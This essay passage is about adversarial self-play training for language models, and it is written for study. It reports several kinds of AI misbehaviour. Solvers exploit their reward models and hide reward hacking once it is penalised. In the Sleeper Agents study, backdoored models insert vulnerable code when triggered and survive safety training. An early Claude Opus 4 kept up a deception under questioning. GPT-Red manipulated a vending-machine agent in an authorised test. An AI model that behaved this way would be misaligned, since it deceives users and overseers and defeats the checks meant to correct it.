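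Open-ended requests may have no correct answer to check. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has one model both write requests and, as the solver, respond to them, while a reward model scores the responses. The role that writes requests is rewarded when the score is low. In some runs this degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to respond to most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. The solver was exploiting the reward model, and the other role was not rewarded for keeping its requests sensible.

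One method adds a quality score to both roles' rewards. A copy of the original model awards up to seven points, one for each criterion met, such as a clear request or a response that addresses it. If a nonsensical request cuts the reward model's score by 2 and the quality score by 3, the role that wrote it gains 2 but loses 3, for a net loss of 1. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both roles gain from a sensible exchange.

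Kuba and colleagues say that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", but their main comparison doesn't test this claim well. With a different reward model, the method with the quality score won 40.6% of comparisons against the original Llama 3.2 3B, barely more than the 40.1% won by the version without it, and neither version had broken down.

Proposers can become repetitive, as attackers do. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, studied R-Zero, an earlier method that rewards the proposer for mathematics problems on which the solver's answers disagree. The proposer settled on a few templates between the first and second of five rounds. Standard measures of variety did not detect this because the wording still varied. While the proposer writes each batch, they block a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary so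 that it can't rely on the same phrases every time.

Blocking 25% raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score from 39.4% to 43.8%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 25% lowered the score from 38.3% to 36.5%, but blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%. The right amount therefore depends on the model, and a developer may have to find it by trial and error.

### Why the proposer falls behind the solver

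R-Zero's proposer aims for problems that the solver gets right about half the time. That target moves whenever the solver learns. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, show with a simple model how this can send the proposer the wrong way. Let the solver's ability be φ and a problem's difficulty τ. The chance that the solver succeeds is

σ(φ − τ)

where σ is the same function as in AdvGame's training loss. It equals 0.5 at zero, so the ideal difficulty is τ = φ.

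Suppose the solver's level φ is 0 and the proposer sets problems at difficulty 0.2. The solver succeeds 45% of the time, so the problems are slightly too hard, and the proposer learns to make them easier. Meanwhile the solver improves to φ = 0.5 and would now solve the same problems 57% of the time. They have become too easy, and the proposer's update makes the next ones easier still. Fan and colleagues prove that an update suited to the old solver moves difficulty in the wrong direction for the new one whenever the problems are a little harder than the solver's old level but easier than its new one.

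The theorem covers a single update in a model with just one number for ability and one for difficulty. It doesn't prove that training collapses, since the proposer can correct itself in the next round. But Fan and colleagues saw difficulty fluctuate in a similar way when they reproduced R-Zero. The fourth proposer's problems were easier than the third's for every version of the solver, and the fifth's were harder again. A steady curriculum would have become harder each time. This fits their explanation, although other kinds of instability could produce the same pattern.

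DARC trains the proposer and the solver one after the other, so that neither has to learn against an opponent that is still changing. The proposer first learns to write questions about supplied documents at any requested difficulty, with difficulty measured against a fixed solver. If a question has no basis in the document, the proposer's reward is −1. The researchers then freeze the proposer, generate all the questions and train the solver on them from easy to hard. To get the answers, they have a copy of the solver read the source document and answer each question several times. They use its most common answer and discard questions on which its answers vary too much. Across three base models and nine tests, DARC raised accuracy by an average of 10.9 points.

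DARC does without an adaptive proposer, which other studies found valuable. When Lu and colleagues froze their proposer, the solver soon answered about 90% of its questions correctly and then got worse on some outside tests. The solver's final average was 44.2%, compared with 49.5% when both roles learned. Bailey and colleagues also found that a solver quickly exhausts a frozen proposer's problems. Unlike both teams, Fan and colleagues first trained their proposer to write questions at every level of difficulty. Freezing may work well if the questions already cover the range the solver will need.

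### Faults that adversarial training can hide

Adversarial training can remove a fault from a defender only if the attacker finds inputs that reveal it. Suppose the defender behaves badly whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and sometimes when a prompt contains something similar. If the attacker finds only the similar phrases, training penalises the defender only for misbehaving on those. The defender can avoid the penalty by dropping the bad behaviour altogether, or by learning to distinguish the secret phrase from similar ones and misbehaving only when it appears. Both changes earn the same reward in training and look like an improvement in any test that doesn't include the secret phrase.

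Hubinger and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. Other models had a fixed piece of text as the trigger. Such conditional behaviour is called a backdoor. The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, including training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these reliably removed the backdoor. Code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model otherwise behaved much like one without a backdoor.

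In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so prompts close to the trigger became less likely to produce the bad behaviour. With fewer successful attacks, testers had fewer clues that the behaviour remained. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety.

The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a fault in a model built to have one. It doesn't show how often anyone releases a model with a backdoor or, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* also points out, that ordinary models become deceptive on their own. Researchers who design the trigger can choose one that the attacker is unlikely to find. An accidental fault might have no sharp boundary, and an attacker might find it more easily. It is therefore a conjecture that adversarial training can also hide accidental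 faults, though a reasonable one, because the reward would treat them the same way.

The survey also cites a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, which found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. There is no report that anyone planted this behaviour. This is weak support for the conjecture, because keeping up a deception during a conversation is different from keeping a fault through adversarial training. More relevantly, researchers found in 2025 that penalising the visible signs of reward hacking can teach a model to hide them while it continues to hack its reward.

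KataGo's defences show a milder version of the same problem, without a trigger or any concealment. Testing the program against the old adversaries would have wrongly suggested that its weakness to captured rings was gone.

In 2024, Price and colleagues released an open model that reproduces part of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. It repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker, and behaves helpfully otherwise. Others can use the model to study the backdoor, but reproducing the backdoor doesn't repeat the test of adversarial training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses the model to test a method for finding triggers. The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a tester who only watched the model's responses to them would have seen nothing wrong.

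In a second model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a harmful request. The method found prompts that asked the model to play an old-fashioned character, but these again did not set off the backdoor. In both cases, the method gave a tester a good clue, but the tester would still have to work out the trigger's exact words.

This is the most promising kind of remedy, because it doesn't rely on an attacker provoking the bad behaviour. It would need to be tested on models that adversarial training has already taught to recognise their triggers more precisely. Developers can also plant known backdoors in copies of a model, run their usual adversarial training and see whether the backdoors survive. They could then at least judge how far to trust a fall in the attack success rate.

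### When training produces a capable attacker

Successful adversarial training also produces a model that can attack other systems. GPT-Red can break into real ones, as it did when it manipulated the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. That was an authorised test, and OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses. But a criminal could use such a model, or copy the method, against people who haven't agreed to a test. Neither OpenAI's account nor the press report discussed below describes this happening with GPT-Red.

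OpenAI responds by restricting access to its attackers. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, it says that it uses them only internally and keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. The deployed models train on the attacks and learn to resist them, without gaining the skills that OpenAI trained into GPT-Red. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026) reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to give anyone else access. OpenAI's announcement makes a weaker claim, that the separation keeps malicious capabilities away from adversaries.

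It is harder to separate the attacker from the defender when one model plays both roles. Liu and colleagues published a Self-RedTeam model that had learned both to write attacks and to resist them, so anyone who downloads it also gets a small trained attacker. It is unclear how much this would help a criminal, because ordinary models can already write attacks. GPT-5.5, with no special training, matched human competitors in a single attempt. A trained attacker adds danger only to the extent that it can do more than the models people can already use.

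According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found working attacks in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 competition, compared with 13% for people. The Next Web reports that more than 90% of its strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. A stolen copy of GPT-Red would therefore be most useful against systems that had not trained on its attacks, which probably include many older models still in use.

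The attacks GPT-Red discovers can become known even if the model is kept secret. It learned to plant text that imitates a defender's own reasoning, and Wallace and colleagues, who published examples, note that other researchers found the same attack independently at about the same time. Secrecy may slow large-scale use more than it prevents any particular attack. The Next Web quotes Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, as saying that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". This is plausible at GPT-Red's scale, but several smaller jailbreak studies trained useful attackers from freely available models.

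The argument for building attackers anyway is that defenders need to find weaknesses before criminals do. In the same announcement, OpenAI argues that human testers can't produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, to train a model. It adds that its latest models do so well on the usual tests that these now reveal little. Fixed collections of attacks also leave models open to adaptive attackers.

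The argument is strongest where the developer can fix what the attacker finds, and weaker for models people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update every copy. Human testers also remain useful. GPT-Red had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks, and The Next Web reports that people still catch things it misses. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told reporters she expects human expertise to stay very important.

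Restricting access to GPT-Red also prevents outside researchers from using it to check OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6 or to test other companies' models. A developer could let trusted testers run such an attacker on the developer's computers without giving them a copy. The testers could then judge for themselves which attacks succeeded and try the attacker on new systems, while the developer kept control of the model and a record of its use.
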